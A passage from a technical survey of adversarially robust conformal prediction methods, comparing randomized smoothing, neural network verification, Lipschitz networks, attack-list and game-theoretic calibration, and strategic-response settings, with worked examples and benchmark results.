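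The difference is largest for labels that almost always fail. Suppose a label fails on all 150 noisy copies of an image, and the operator accepts a 0.001 probability that the bound is wrong. The binomial calculation bounds the label's true pass rate at 4.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which RSCP+ uses, gives a looser bound of 15.2% for the same result, and would need about 1,700 copies with no passes to reach 4.5%. The Bernstein inequality, which CAS uses for test images, gives 11.9%.

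The binomial calculation has a much smaller advantage over Hoeffding's inequality when a label passes on 60% of the copies, with an error of about 0.13 instead of 0.15. But most of the 1,000 ImageNet labels are clearly wrong for any given image and have pass rates near zero, where the calculation helps most.

BinCP is also less sensitive to a mismatch between the noise used in training and the noise used for prediction. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.25 but used with σ = 0.5, CAS returned all ten labels at every distance tested, while BinCP returned between 6.8 and 9.0 labels on average. Sets this large are still not very useful, so operators should match the two noise levels with either method.

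To reduce the computation needed for ordinary classification certificates, *RRISE* (2026) replaces the sampling for each input with a model trained to estimate the smoothed probabilities.

### One noisy copy per image

BinCP certifies images one by one, so it has to estimate a pass rate for each image. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* instead certifies the average coverage of the whole procedure. Its method, RCP1, needs only one noisy copy of each image.

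1. Add noise once to each calibration image and compute the true label's nonconformity score.
2. Calculate a raised coverage level, 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).
3. Set the threshold q from the noisy calibration scores as in ordinary conformal prediction, but for coverage of 1 − α′.
4. Add fresh noise once to the test image and return every label with a score of at most q.

To guarantee 90% coverage under attack when r/σ = 0.5, the operator calibrates for 96.3% coverage on noisy data. This is Φ(1.282 + 0.5), where 1.282 is Φ⁻¹(0.9). With 99 calibration images, q is the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th. If the operator calibrated for only 90%, the guarantee under attack would be Φ(1.282 − 0.5), or 78%.

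For the proof, fix the calibration data and their noise, and consider a clean test image. Let β be the probability, over the fresh noise in step 4, that the prediction set contains the true label. An attack within distance r can lower this probability at most to

h(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

With noise added, the calibration images and a clean test image are exchangeable, so the average of β over random test images and calibration samples is at least 96.3%. Coverage can't fall below h(0.963) = 90%, even if β varies a lot between images, because h is convex and the average of h(β) is therefore never lower than h of the average β.

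For example, suppose β is 100% for half the images and 92.6% for the other half, which averages 96.3%. An attack can lower the 92.6% to 82.8% but can't lower the 100%, so coverage under attack is at least 91.4%. The guarantee is tightest when β is 96.3% for every image, and an attack can then lower all of them to 90%.

RCP1 can set a threshold with the right average β without needing β for any particular image. A single noisy copy provides very little information about one image's β, but the copies of all the calibration images together are enough to set the threshold. Because RCP1 estimates no average score or pass rate, it also needs no correction for sampling error.

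### Comparing set sizes, distances and running time

The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for ResNet classifiers trained on noisy images, with a 90% coverage target and σ = 0.5. The results with 2,000 copies come from Zargarbashi and Bojchevski. The other two columns of set sizes come from the RCP1 experiments, which report BinCP's results as differences from RCP1's. The second column follows from the formula for the raised coverage level.

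| Distance r | RCP1 calibrates for | CAS, 2,000 copies | BinCP, 2,000 copies | BinCP, 150 copies | RCP1, 1 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.37 | 97.8% | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 5.7 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 10 |

With 2,000 copies, BinCP's sets are 12% to 25% smaller than those of CAS. With 150 copies, BinCP needs less than a tenth of the model calls that CAS makes with 2,000, but its sets are somewhat larger. RCP1 does better than BinCP with 150 copies at short distances and worse at long ones. At a distance of 0.25, RCP1's coverage on clean images was 96.6%, close to the 96.3% it calibrates for.

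RCP1 jumps to ten labels at a distance of 0.75 because the calibration sample is too small. Each run used about 205 calibration images, but calibrating for 99.7% coverage requires at least 370. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the sorted list of calibration scores, so the method returns every label. A larger calibration sample would fix this without any extra model calls at test time. BinCP doesn't have this problem because it calibrates for coverage only slightly above 90% and handles the attack by lowering the required pass rate.

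Set size also depends on the noise level σ. With 2,000 copies and a distance of 0.12, BinCP's sets averaged 1.7 labels at σ = 0.12, 2.0 at σ = 0.25 and 2.6 at σ = 0.5. At a distance of 0.5, the averages for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 were almost equal, at about 3.5 labels. Weaker noise therefore gives smaller sets against small perturbations, but this advantage disappears as the perturbations grow.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, RCP1's sets averaged 14 labels at a distance of 0.06, 34 at 0.25 and 98 at 0.5. At 0.25, 43% of the sets had ten labels or fewer. RCP1's sets are about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies per image. At the same distance and noise level, RSCP+ with its transformed score averaged 10.3 labels but used 1,024 copies.

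RSCP+ also had much more labelled data in its original tests, which used 5,250 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and calibration. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski repeated the comparison with about 380 labelled images in total, and BinCP produced smaller sets than RSCP+. An operator with thousands of labelled images and plenty of computing time has less reason to switch to BinCP.

RCP1's speed is most useful with large models. One system in the RCP1 experiments uses a network to remove noise from ImageNet images and a vision transformer to classify them. On one graphics processor, this system took 33 seconds to process 1,000 images with one noisy copy of each, and 71 minutes with 128 copies of each. An operator can use the time saved to run a more accurate classifier, which also makes the prediction sets smaller.

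### What averaging over the noise gives up

Apart from sampling errors, CAS and BinCP guarantee that an attack can't remove the true label from an image's set if their non-robust versions would have included it for the clean image. RCP1 guarantees only that coverage under attack is at least 90% on average over images, calibration samples and noise, so an attack could still remove the true label from an individual image's set.

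This average includes the fresh noise in step 4, so, as with RSCP+, the attacker must not be able to predict that noise. Predictable noise does more harm to RCP1, because RCP1 with a fixed noise pattern is an ordinary network with a constant added to its input. With predictable noise in CAS or BinCP, the attacker would still have to find one perturbation that works on many noisy copies at once.

RCP1 may also return different prediction sets for the same image, because each run uses different noise. In the CIFAR-10 tests, its sets varied considerably more between runs than those of BinCP with 150 copies.

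An attacker who can resubmit an image may be able to exploit the randomness of the noise. Suppose the true label of an attacked image stays in the set with probability 90%. If the attacker submits the image ten times and the system draws new noise each time, the probability that at least one set omits the true label is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The guarantee still holds for each submission, but it offers little protection if the attacker needs only one failure. Reusing the first answer for identical images would not help much, since the attacker could change one pixel slightly before each attempt.

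### Robust risk control with one noisy copy

The same argument works for conformal risk control. For a loss between 0 and 1, the operator adds noise once to each input and lowers the target risk from α to Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also uses one noisy copy of each input for robust risk control.

The RCP1 experiments tested this on street scenes, where the system marks all the pixels that might show a pedestrian. The target was to miss at most 15% of the pedestrian pixels. With σ = 0.25 and a distance of 0.06, r/σ is 0.24, so the operator has to calibrate for a miss rate of 10.1%. The system then missed 11.1% on average, with large differences between images. The robust version marked 25.2% of the average image, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary version. Pedestrians took up only 1.6%. These figures come from a single run with 100 calibration images,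 so they give only a rough idea of how much robustness enlarges the marked area.

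## Bounding scores by neural network verification

A neural network verifier can bound how far an attack can move a score, without the noisy copies that smoothing needs. It uses the network's weights to calculate lower and upper bounds on the outputs for every input in the perturbation ball. Jeary and colleagues use these bounds to calculate the conformal threshold in a method called verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP). VRCP has no sampling error to correct for, but so far it has worked only on fairly small networks.

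### How a verifier limits the outputs

The simplest verifier, interval bound propagation, takes a range for each pixel and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a pixel p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes a = 2p, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another computes b = p. For the output a − b, the verifier subtracts the highest b from the lowest a and the lowest b from the highest a, which gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8. But a − b equals p, so the real range is 0.4 to 0.6. The calculated range is valid but three times as wide as the real one, because the method lets a and b vary independently even though both depend on p. In a deep network, this extra width builds up from layer to layer.

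A tighter verifier called CROWN bounds each unit by linear functions of earlier units and substitutes these back to the pixels. In the example, it would find 2p − p = p and the exact range. But CROWN must approximate the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the ReLU's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, its graph has a kink, and CROWN encloses it between straight lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). For z between −1 and 3, this line is at 0.75 when z = 0, although the real output there is 0. The bounds still hold for the real network because its exact outputs are a subset of those the approximation allows, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

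A verifier can remove this slack by splitting each such unit into two cases, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and checking every combination. Thirty such units may produce a billion combinations. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete. Verifiers therefore often compute valid but loose limits instead.

### Using the limits at test time or at calibration time

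VRCP's nonconformity score is 1 minus the softmax score, so an upper limit on a label's softmax score gives a lower limit on its nonconformity score, and vice versa. The method has two variants:

- VRCP-I calibrates in the ordinary way. It then runs the verifier on each test image and returns every label whose lowest possible score in the ball around that image is at most q.
- VRCP-C runs the verifier on the clean calibration images and sets the threshold from the highest possible score of each true label. At test time it uses ordinary scores.

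Suppose an operator has 99 calibration images and wants 90% coverage. The 90th smallest ordinary score is 0.70, and the 90th smallest of the highest possible scores is 0.80. The system then receives an image that an attacker may have altered.

| Label | Score | Verified range of the score | VRCP-I (lowest score ≤ 0.70) | VRCP-C (score ≤ 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.58 | included | included |
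| Dog | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.86 | included | included |
| Fox | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.93 | left out | left out |

Ordinary conformal prediction would return only "cat". If the image is an altered photograph of a dog, the clean photograph lies in the ball around the received one, so its score for "dog" was between 0.62 and 0.86. That score may have been below the 0.70 threshold, so VRCP-I has to include "dog". If the photograph shows a fox, its clean score for "fox" was at least 0.76, and ordinary conformal prediction would have missed the label even without an attack. Such misses already count toward the permitted 10%. VRCP-I therefore never omits a true label that the ordinary method would have included for the clean image.

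VRCP-C keeps coverage for the same reason as conformal risk control with worst-case losses. With probability at least 90%, the highest possible score of the clean test image's true label is at most 0.80, so no altered version in the ball can give that label a score above 0.80. Loose limits don't invalidate either argument, but they enlarge the prediction sets.

The variants differ mainly in when they run verification. On the CIFAR-100 network of Jeary and colleagues, verification took about 7.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothed scores. VRCP-C would need nine hours for their 4,500 calibration images and would then run as fast as ordinary conformal prediction. VRCP-I would take 7.2 seconds for every new image, but the operator could choose a different radius each time without recalibrating.

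### Set sizes on images

Jeary and colleagues compared VRCP with RSCP+ and its transformed score (PTT), using 1,024 noisy copies per image. They attacked the test images with PGD, within a straight-line distance of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two benchmarks. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The table gives average set sizes, with coverage in brackets, for a target coverage of 90%.

| Benchmark | Ordinary conformal | RSCP+ with PTT | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
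|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (87.8%) | 8.4 (98.3%) | 4.5 (98.6%) | 5.0 (99.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.7 (89.0%) | 26.4 (92.5%) | 22.5 (97.1%) | 23.7 (98.3%) |
| TinyImageNet | 38.2 (88.6%) | 90.6 (93.1%) | 72.5 (95.8%) | 77.8 (96.5%) |

The attacks lowered ordinary coverage to only between one and two points below the target. VRCP-I recovers the lost coverage, but its prediction sets are about two to three times as large. Its coverage is well above 90%, probably because the verified bounds are loose and PGD doesn't always find the worst perturbation.

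The comparison with smoothing also favors VRCP more than it appears to, because Jeary and colleagues didn't train their networks on noisy images, which smoothing needs in order to work well. With noise-trained networks, Yan and colleagues had already achieved sets averaging 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.125, about four times the distance in Jeary and colleagues' comparison. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski raise the same objection, citing their own results with BinCP, which produced smaller sets than VRCP at distances up to ten times as large. They used much deeper classifiers, though, so part of the difference may come from the networks. VRCP might also do better with adversarially trained networks, which usually allow tighter limits.

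### Other perturbation balls and regression

VRCP was the first robust conformal method to handle perturbations measured by distances other than straight-line (ℓ2) distance. When Jeary and colleagues let every pixel value on CIFAR-10 change by up to 0.001, VRCP-I had 94.7% coverage with 2.3 labels per set, and ordinary conformal prediction had 87.2% with 1.7. That perturbation is about a quarter of one level in an ordinary image file and about a thirtieth of the 8/255 common in adversarial training. VRCP's advantage in handling other distances has narrowed, since BinCP and RCP1 can use any perturbation ball for which a suitable smoothing certificate exists.

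VRCP was also the first such method for regression, where the answer is a number and the prediction set is an interval. A network predicts a low and a high quantile, and calibration widens the interval between them by q at each end. VRCP-I applies the same widening to the interval from the verifier's lower limit on the low quantile to its upper limit on the high one. If the network predicts 2.0 to 3.0, the verifier's limits are 1.8 and 3.3, and q is 0.1, then VRCP-I returns 1.7 to 3.4 instead of 1.9 to 3.1.

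Jeary and colleagues tested this on three simulated games in which several agents move around a plane. A three-layer network predicted the total reward over five steps from the starting positions. In a game with one hostile agent, an attack that could change each input by 0.04 lowered the ordinary method's coverage to 74.5%. VRCP-C raised coverage to 96.6% and VRCP-I to 98.5%, with intervals 64% and 74% longer. The attack took only one step, so a stronger one might have lowered the ordinary method's coverage further.

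### Networks with a built-in limit

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. An operator who knows L for a network can bound the scores without running a verifier, but the simplest estimate of L for an ordinary network, the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, can be very large. If each of ten layers could double a distance, the product would be 1,024, and the bound would allow a perturbation of 0.03 to move an output by about 31.

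Massena and colleagues avoid this by training networks whose layers cannot increase distances, so L is 1 at any depth. Their method, lip-rcp, scores a label y by 1 − sigmoid((f_y − b)/T), where f_y is the network's raw output for y, and b and T are constants. The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the score changes by at most 1/(4T) per unit change in f_y. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change the score by at most ε/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, that is 0.075, so the operator raises a threshold of 0.70 to 0.775. Since the limit is the same for every image, applying it at calibration or test time gives the same sets, with almost no extra computation.

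Massena and colleagues compared methods at a distance of 0.03 on a single CIFAR-10 network of this kind, which had 10.7 million parameters. Lip-rcp returned 1.9 labels on average and took 10 seconds for a whole run. CAS, the smoothing method that bounds the distribution of scores, returned 2.3 labels and took 2,615 seconds with 1,024 noisy copies. Its sets could probably be smaller, because Massena and colleagues didn't tune its noise level. CROWN ran out of memory.

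On ImageNet, at a distance of 0.02, lip-rcp returned 111 labels on average with 97.4% coverage, while CAS returned all 1,000. Lip-rcp took 0.012 seconds per image and CAS took 7.9 seconds. But CAS used a ResNet50 that was not trained with noise. The newer smoothing method RCP1 returned 14 labels at a distance of 0.06 in its own tests, with a different network. On ImageNet, lip-rcp's advantage is therefore speed rather than set size.

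The limits also protect against altered calibration images. With 4,750 calibration images on CIFAR-10, guarding against changes of up to 0.25 in any 50 of them increased the average prediction set only from 2.07 to 2.19 labels. Like the test-time guarantee, this protection covers only changes measured by straight-line distance.

### Network size and access to the weights

The largest network that Jeary and colleagues verified had four convolutional and two linear layers, and labelled only 29.7% of TinyImageNet test images correctly. They expect exact verification to be infeasible for large networks and approximate bounds to be too loose to be useful.

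Verification software has improved since, but the problem remains open according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning tool, a descendant of CROWN, supports transformers, and the benchmarks included the much larger VGG16. However, a competition entry only has to prove or refute a stated property within a time limit, whereas VRCP needs bounds on the scores that are tight enough to give small prediction sets. One competing tool handles larger networks by using conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

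Massena and colleagues used Lipschitz networks with up to 25 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and one with twelve residual blocks on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. It reports certified accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, but no results for conformal sets. Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but the operator has to train a Lipschitz network specially and cannot add the guarantee to an existing model.

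Smoothing can work with query access alone, while a verifier needs the model's weights. However, verified bounds involve no randomness at test time. An attacker could resubmit an image to RCP1 until the random noise removed the true label from the prediction set. VRCP-I keeps every label that the ordinary method would have included for the clean image, no matter how many perturbations within the ball the attacker tries.

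### Guarding only against known attacks

In *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) argue that these guarantees cover too many perturbations. A perturbation ball contains damaging images that no practical search would find, so nobody can test a claim about all of them, and guarding against them makes the prediction sets too large.

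Their attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters, and tries to make it predict any wrong label. However, the attacker can only use attacks from a list the defender already has, with the listed settings, such as PGD with 100 steps of a given size. The attacker can choose the most damaging attack on the list for each image.

The defence, PERCP, works like VRCP-C but replaces the verifier's upper limit with the highest score that the listed attacks actually reach.

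1. Run every listed attack on every calibration image and keep the version, clean or attacked, with the lowest softmax score for the true label.
2. Set the threshold from the nonconformity scores of these versions.
3. Use ordinary scores at test time.

By the same argument as for VRCP-C, coverage is at least 1 − α against any attack on the list.

PERCP works on any network the defender can attack, and at much larger distances than verification. Carlevaro and colleagues allowed changes of 4/255 per pixel on ImageNet and calibrated on the worst of four attacks. A large, adversarially robust transformer returned 8.4 labels on average, while an ordinary ResNet-50 returned all 1,000. On CIFAR-10, at a straight-line distance of 0.5, a robust network returned 1.9 labels and an ordinary one 9.1. Coverage was close to 90% in most of these tests, but the same attacks were used for calibration and testing,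 so the results are little evidence of coverage against other attackers.

The comparison of PERCP with VRCP is less convincing. On the small networks and distances from the VRCP experiments, the reported set sizes for CIFAR-100 are 4.2 labels for PERCP, 7.8 for ordinary conformal prediction and 25.1 for VRCP-I. For TinyImageNet, they are 12.3 for PERCP and 35.9 for ordinary conformal prediction. But PERCP's threshold can't be lower than the ordinary one, so on the same network and test images, its sets can't be smaller than the ordinary ones. The reported results must therefore differ in something besides the method, so the size of PERCP's advantage over VRCP is uncertain.

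A guarantee over the whole ball is also useful despite the objection about untestable claims, because it rests on a proof and the operator can rely on it without finding the worst image. PERCP's guarantee depends on the list of attacks used for calibration. In the experiments, the prediction sets grew when Carlevaro and colleagues calibrated on stronger attacks, so a list of weak attacks sets the threshold too low. They acknowledge that PERCP can't protect against a new attack in advance, although the defender can add it to the list once someone discovers it. The theorem doesn't cover even small variations on a listed attack, such as PGD with 200 steps when the list contains PGD with 100.

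## Calibrating against attackers who respond to the rule

PERCP covers a list of known attacks instead of every perturbation in a ball. Several other conformal methods also replace the ball with assumptions about the attacker's behaviour, such as how strongly they will perturb an input or which of their own features they can change. These methods can work where a guarantee for the whole ball would make the prediction sets useless, but they protect the operator only while attackers behave as assumed.

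### Calibrating at one attack strength

An operator who expects attacks can attack every calibration image, changing each pixel by up to ε_cal, and set the threshold from the resulting scores. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies how well this works when the attacker later perturbs test images by up to ε_test, which the operator doesn't know. If the two strengths are equal and both sides use the same attack method, the attacked calibration and test images are exchangeable, so coverage is at least 1 − α.

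For unequal strengths, Qian and Xing give an approximation for small perturbations. In a simplified version, an attack of strength ε raises every true label's nonconformity score by about G · ε, where G measures how steeply the classifier's softmax score changes with the image. Attacking the calibration images therefore raises the threshold by G · ε_cal, while attacking the test image raises its score by G · ε_test. If d is the density of clean scores near the threshold, then

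coverage ≈ 1 − α + d · G · (ε_cal − ε_test)

Coverage stays within β of the target as long as the attack strength at test time, ε_test, differs from the strength used in calibration, ε_cal, by at most β/(d · G). Calibrating against a stronger attack shifts the range of test strengths that meet this condition upwards without changing its width. The formula in the 2025 paper gives a range half as wide because a step in the proof counts the difference between the two strengths twice.

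Qian and Xing tested vision transformers with a target coverage of 90%, and treated coverage between 88% and 92% as acceptable. Coverage above 92% is safe, but the prediction sets are larger than necessary. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for training, calibration and testing. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

With a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained at 4/255 and calibrated at 8/255, coverage was acceptable for test attacks between 6/255 and 11/255. Calibrating at 16/255 moved the range to 14/255 through 20/255. These ranges agree fairly well with the approximation. With calibration at 8/255, coverage fell by about 0.6 points for each additional 1/255, so a tolerance of two points should allow a difference of about 3/255 in either direction.

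The strength used in training matters at least as much. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for classifiers calibrated at 8/255.

| Training attack | Coverage at 2/255 | Coverage at 8/255 | Coverage at 14/255 | Labels per set at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
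| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

Without adversarial training, the operator gets roughly the right coverage by returning eight of the ten labels. The classifier trained at 8/255 gets acceptable coverage at every attack strength tested from 2/255 to 14/255, with only about three labels per set.

The last two rows contradict the theory. For these classifiers, coverage is lowest under the weakest attack, so an attacker would do more damage with a smaller perturbation. Calibrating with a stronger attack can also lower coverage instead of raising it. Under a test attack of 10/255, the classifier trained at 16/255 had 92.2% coverage when calibrated at 8/255 but 87.1% when calibrated at 16/255. A likely reason is that training with a one-step attack can make a network robust to that attack but leave it vulnerable to other perturbations, including smaller ones.

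PERCP reduces this problem by calibrating on the worst version of each image, clean or attacked, and the attacked versions could cover several attack strengths. Qian and Xing's operator uses a single strength and has no protection if the scores don't rise steadily with attack strength. Their experiments also omit multi-step attacks such as PGD, which might raise the scores more than FGSM at the same strength and so narrow the safe range.

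### A game between classifiers and attacks

An attacker who knows how the operator calibrated the system can choose the attack that works best against it. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, model this as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses an attack. The payoff is the average size of the prediction sets, which the attacker wants to increase and the defender to reduce.

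An earlier version, *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024), describes the players in more detail. The defender has an ordinary classifier, several classifiers each adversarially trained against one attack, and combinations of these. The attacker can use FGSM, PGD or one of two other attacks, or leave the images unchanged.

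1. Attack the calibration images with every attack on the list, calculate a threshold for each and keep the highest.
2. On separate evaluation images, measure the average set size for every pair of classifier and attack.
3. Find the probabilities with which the defender should use each classifier to minimize the largest average set size that any listed attack can cause.

Suppose the defender has two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker has two attacks. Step 2 gives these average set sizes:

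| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2 | 5 |
| Defence B | 4 | 3 |

If the defender always uses A, the attacker chooses attack 2 and the sets contain 5 labels, while always using B leads to attack 1 and sets of 4. If the defender instead uses A with probability p, the average set size is 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p under attack 1 and 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p under attack 2. Both averages are 3.5 when p = 1/4. With any other p, one of the attacks would raise the average above 3.5.

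The attacker can also guarantee an average of 3.5 labels by using each attack half the time, since the average is then (2 + 5)/2 with A and (4 + 3)/2 with B. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and 3.5 is the value of the game. Using A and B equally often would be worse for the defender, because the attacker could then use attack 2 to produce sets of 4 labels on average.

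Mixing helps only if the attacker has to choose an attack before knowing which classifier the defender will use. If the attacker knew the classifier first, they would use attack 2 against A and attack 1 against B, and the average would be 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.25. The defender would then do better by always using B.

In the medical-image experiments, Luo and colleagues found that the best strategy was often to always use one robust classifier. This can happen even if another classifier does better against one of the attacks. For example, if B's sets had 2.5 labels under attack 1 instead of 4, B's worst case would be 3, and using A at all would make the sets larger under attack 2. Solving the game then only identifies the classifier with the best worst case.

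Set size is the only payoff in the game, and coverage depends on the threshold from step 1. That threshold protects against an attacker who uses one listed attack on every image or picks an attack at random. It may fail against one who picks the most effective attack for each image. Out of 100 images, attack 1 might push the true label out of the set for ten, and attack 2 for a different ten. Either attack alone leaves coverage at 90%, but using the more effective one on each image lowers it to 80%. PERCP and other methods that take the worst score of each calibration image before calculating the threshold don't have this weakness.

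Luo and colleagues claim valid coverage and the smallest worst-case sets only for attacks within a known attack space. Against an attack outside that space, the threshold may be too low, so coverage has no guaranteed minimum. The value of the game no longer limits the average set size either. If a new attack caused sets of 6 labels with A and 5 with B, the defender's mixture would average 5.25 instead of 3.5. The defender would have to add the new attack to the attack space, recalibrate and solve the game again.

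Even a familiar attack may count as new if it is computed on a different classifier. In the 2024 version, Luo and colleagues compute the attacks on the ordinary classifier, whichever classifier the defender uses. An attacker with access to one of the adversarially trained classifiers could run PGD directly on it and find more damaging images than those the defender prepared for.

### An attack that enlarges prediction sets

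Attacks designed to change a label don't necessarily produce the largest prediction sets. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, introduce OPSA, short for optimal size attack, which tries to make the sets as large as possible. An attacker usually doesn't know the defender's threshold, so OPSA uses the classifier's output f_y for the true label in its place. For an image within the allowed perturbation, it maximizes

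M = Σ_k σ((f_k − f_y)/T)

where f_k is the output for label k, T is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. Each term is close to 1 if label k has a much higher output than the true label, and close to 0 if it has a much lower one. M therefore roughly counts the labels that the classifier prefers to the true one. With outputs of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", a true label of "dog" and T = 1, M is 1.28. Raising the output for "fox" to 5 increases it to 1.96.

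OPSA works without the threshold because any prediction set that contains the true label must also contain every label with a higher output. An operator who loosens the threshold to preserve coverage under OPSA has to accept these false labels too. If the operator keeps a threshold calibrated on clean data, the true label may drop out of the set instead.

Bao and colleagues report that OPSA produced larger prediction sets than existing attacks did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet. They also use OPSA for adversarial training. They set a threshold with part of the training data, then use the rest to train the classifier to keep the true label in the prediction set and false labels out when images are attacked with OPSA. The resulting classifiers were more robust to OPSA and to other attacks.

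### People who adapt to a published rule

A person who knows how a bank judges loan applications can alter their own application. They may not think of this as an attack, but it breaks exchangeability in the same way. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, describe each possible response as a function Δ that turns a person's original features x into altered features Δ(x). The operator specifies a set 𝒟 of these functions, replaces each calibration score with the highest score that any Δ in 𝒟 could produce, and calculates the threshold as usual. If C is the resulting prediction set, the guarantee is

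P(C(Δ(x)) contains the true label for every Δ in 𝒟) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is the same as for conformal risk control with worst-case losses. The guarantee holds for all responses in 𝒟 at once, so it still holds when a person chooses the one that suits them best.

The operator can use a perturbation ball as 𝒟 or build 𝒟 from what people want and what changes cost them. Csillag and colleagues suggest modeling the response as the x′ that maximizes u(x′) − c(x, x′)/λ, where u is the benefit of having features x′ and c is the cost of changing from x to x′. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the response goes from no change to the fully rational one, and 𝒟 can include all the responses in that range. If the best response is too hard to calculate, the operator can approximate it with a random search or a simulation of how people behave.

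Suppose a bank's prediction set can contain "repays", "defaults" or both, and applicants want "defaults" left out. One applicant in the calibration data, who later defaulted, had a nonconformity score of 0.60 for "defaults". This person could have raised the score to 0.75 by moving debt off a credit card before applying, so the bank calibrates with 0.75. For an applicant who repaid, the same change would lower the score for "repays", so the bank keeps the original score.

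The guarantee assumes that the real responses are in 𝒟, and that they may depend on the nonconformity score but not on the threshold. Publishing the rule can violate the condition on the threshold, because applicants can aim for features that just get them past it. Csillag and colleagues suggest including the response to every possible threshold in 𝒟, which covers this case but may raise the worst-case scores. They also assume that responding doesn't change the true outcome. Moving debt around probably satisfies this assumption, but paying it off may make an applicant less likely to default.

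If the real response isn't in 𝒟, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the real altered features and those from the closest Δ in 𝒟. When responses are fixed, even a tiny error in the assumed response makes this bound useless. If the bank assumes that everyone moves exactly $500 of debt but they actually move $510, the distance is 1. If the amounts are random, with a standard deviation of $100 around an assumed average of $500 and a real average of $510, the distance is only 0.04 and a 90% guarantee becomes 86%. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend random responses in 𝒟. This improves the bound only if people's real behaviour is random too, since the distance between a single fixed amount and any smooth distribution is 1.

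People's responses can also change the data on which the bank retrains its model, which changes the rule and prompts new responses. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies coverage once this cycle has settled and retraining no longer changes the model. Let L be the most the data distribution can change, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every such environment. If L is below 1, the number of cases needed to keep the shortfall in coverage below a given size grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, that is about 4 times as many cases at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. These are worst-case results, and a particular bank may need less data. In the paper's lending example,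 L is the effect of receiving a loan on the probability of repayment, multiplied by the density of applicants near the bank's cutoff. A bank whose model is within ε of the settled one can calibrate in the ordinary way on fresh data and lose at most L · ε in coverage.

### Calibrating on altered network traffic

In network intrusion detection, an attacker controls some parts of the input completely and others hardly at all. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) uses this difference to protect language models that classify network traffic. The models read a text description of a connection, including features such as its duration and packet counts, and choose one of five labels, such as "Probe" or "CredentialAccess". A label's nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns it, and the target coverage is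 95%.

Li first made random changes to the features that an attacker could control directly, such as the numbers of packets and bytes sent. With a LLaMA3-8B model and a threshold calibrated on clean traffic, coverage fell to 84.9% on the HIKARI-2021 benchmark, 39.0% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 9.0% on RT-IoT2022. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of random changes restored coverage to 94.6%, 95.0% and 96.7%.

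The recovered coverage was useful only on HIKARI-2021, where the sets contained about one label, while on CIC-IDS-2018 they averaged 4.2 of the five labels. A higher threshold can let the true label into the set, but it can't improve the model's ranking of the labels. After the changes, the model always ranked the true label in its top two on HIKARI-2021, but only 59% of the time on CIC-IDS-2018.

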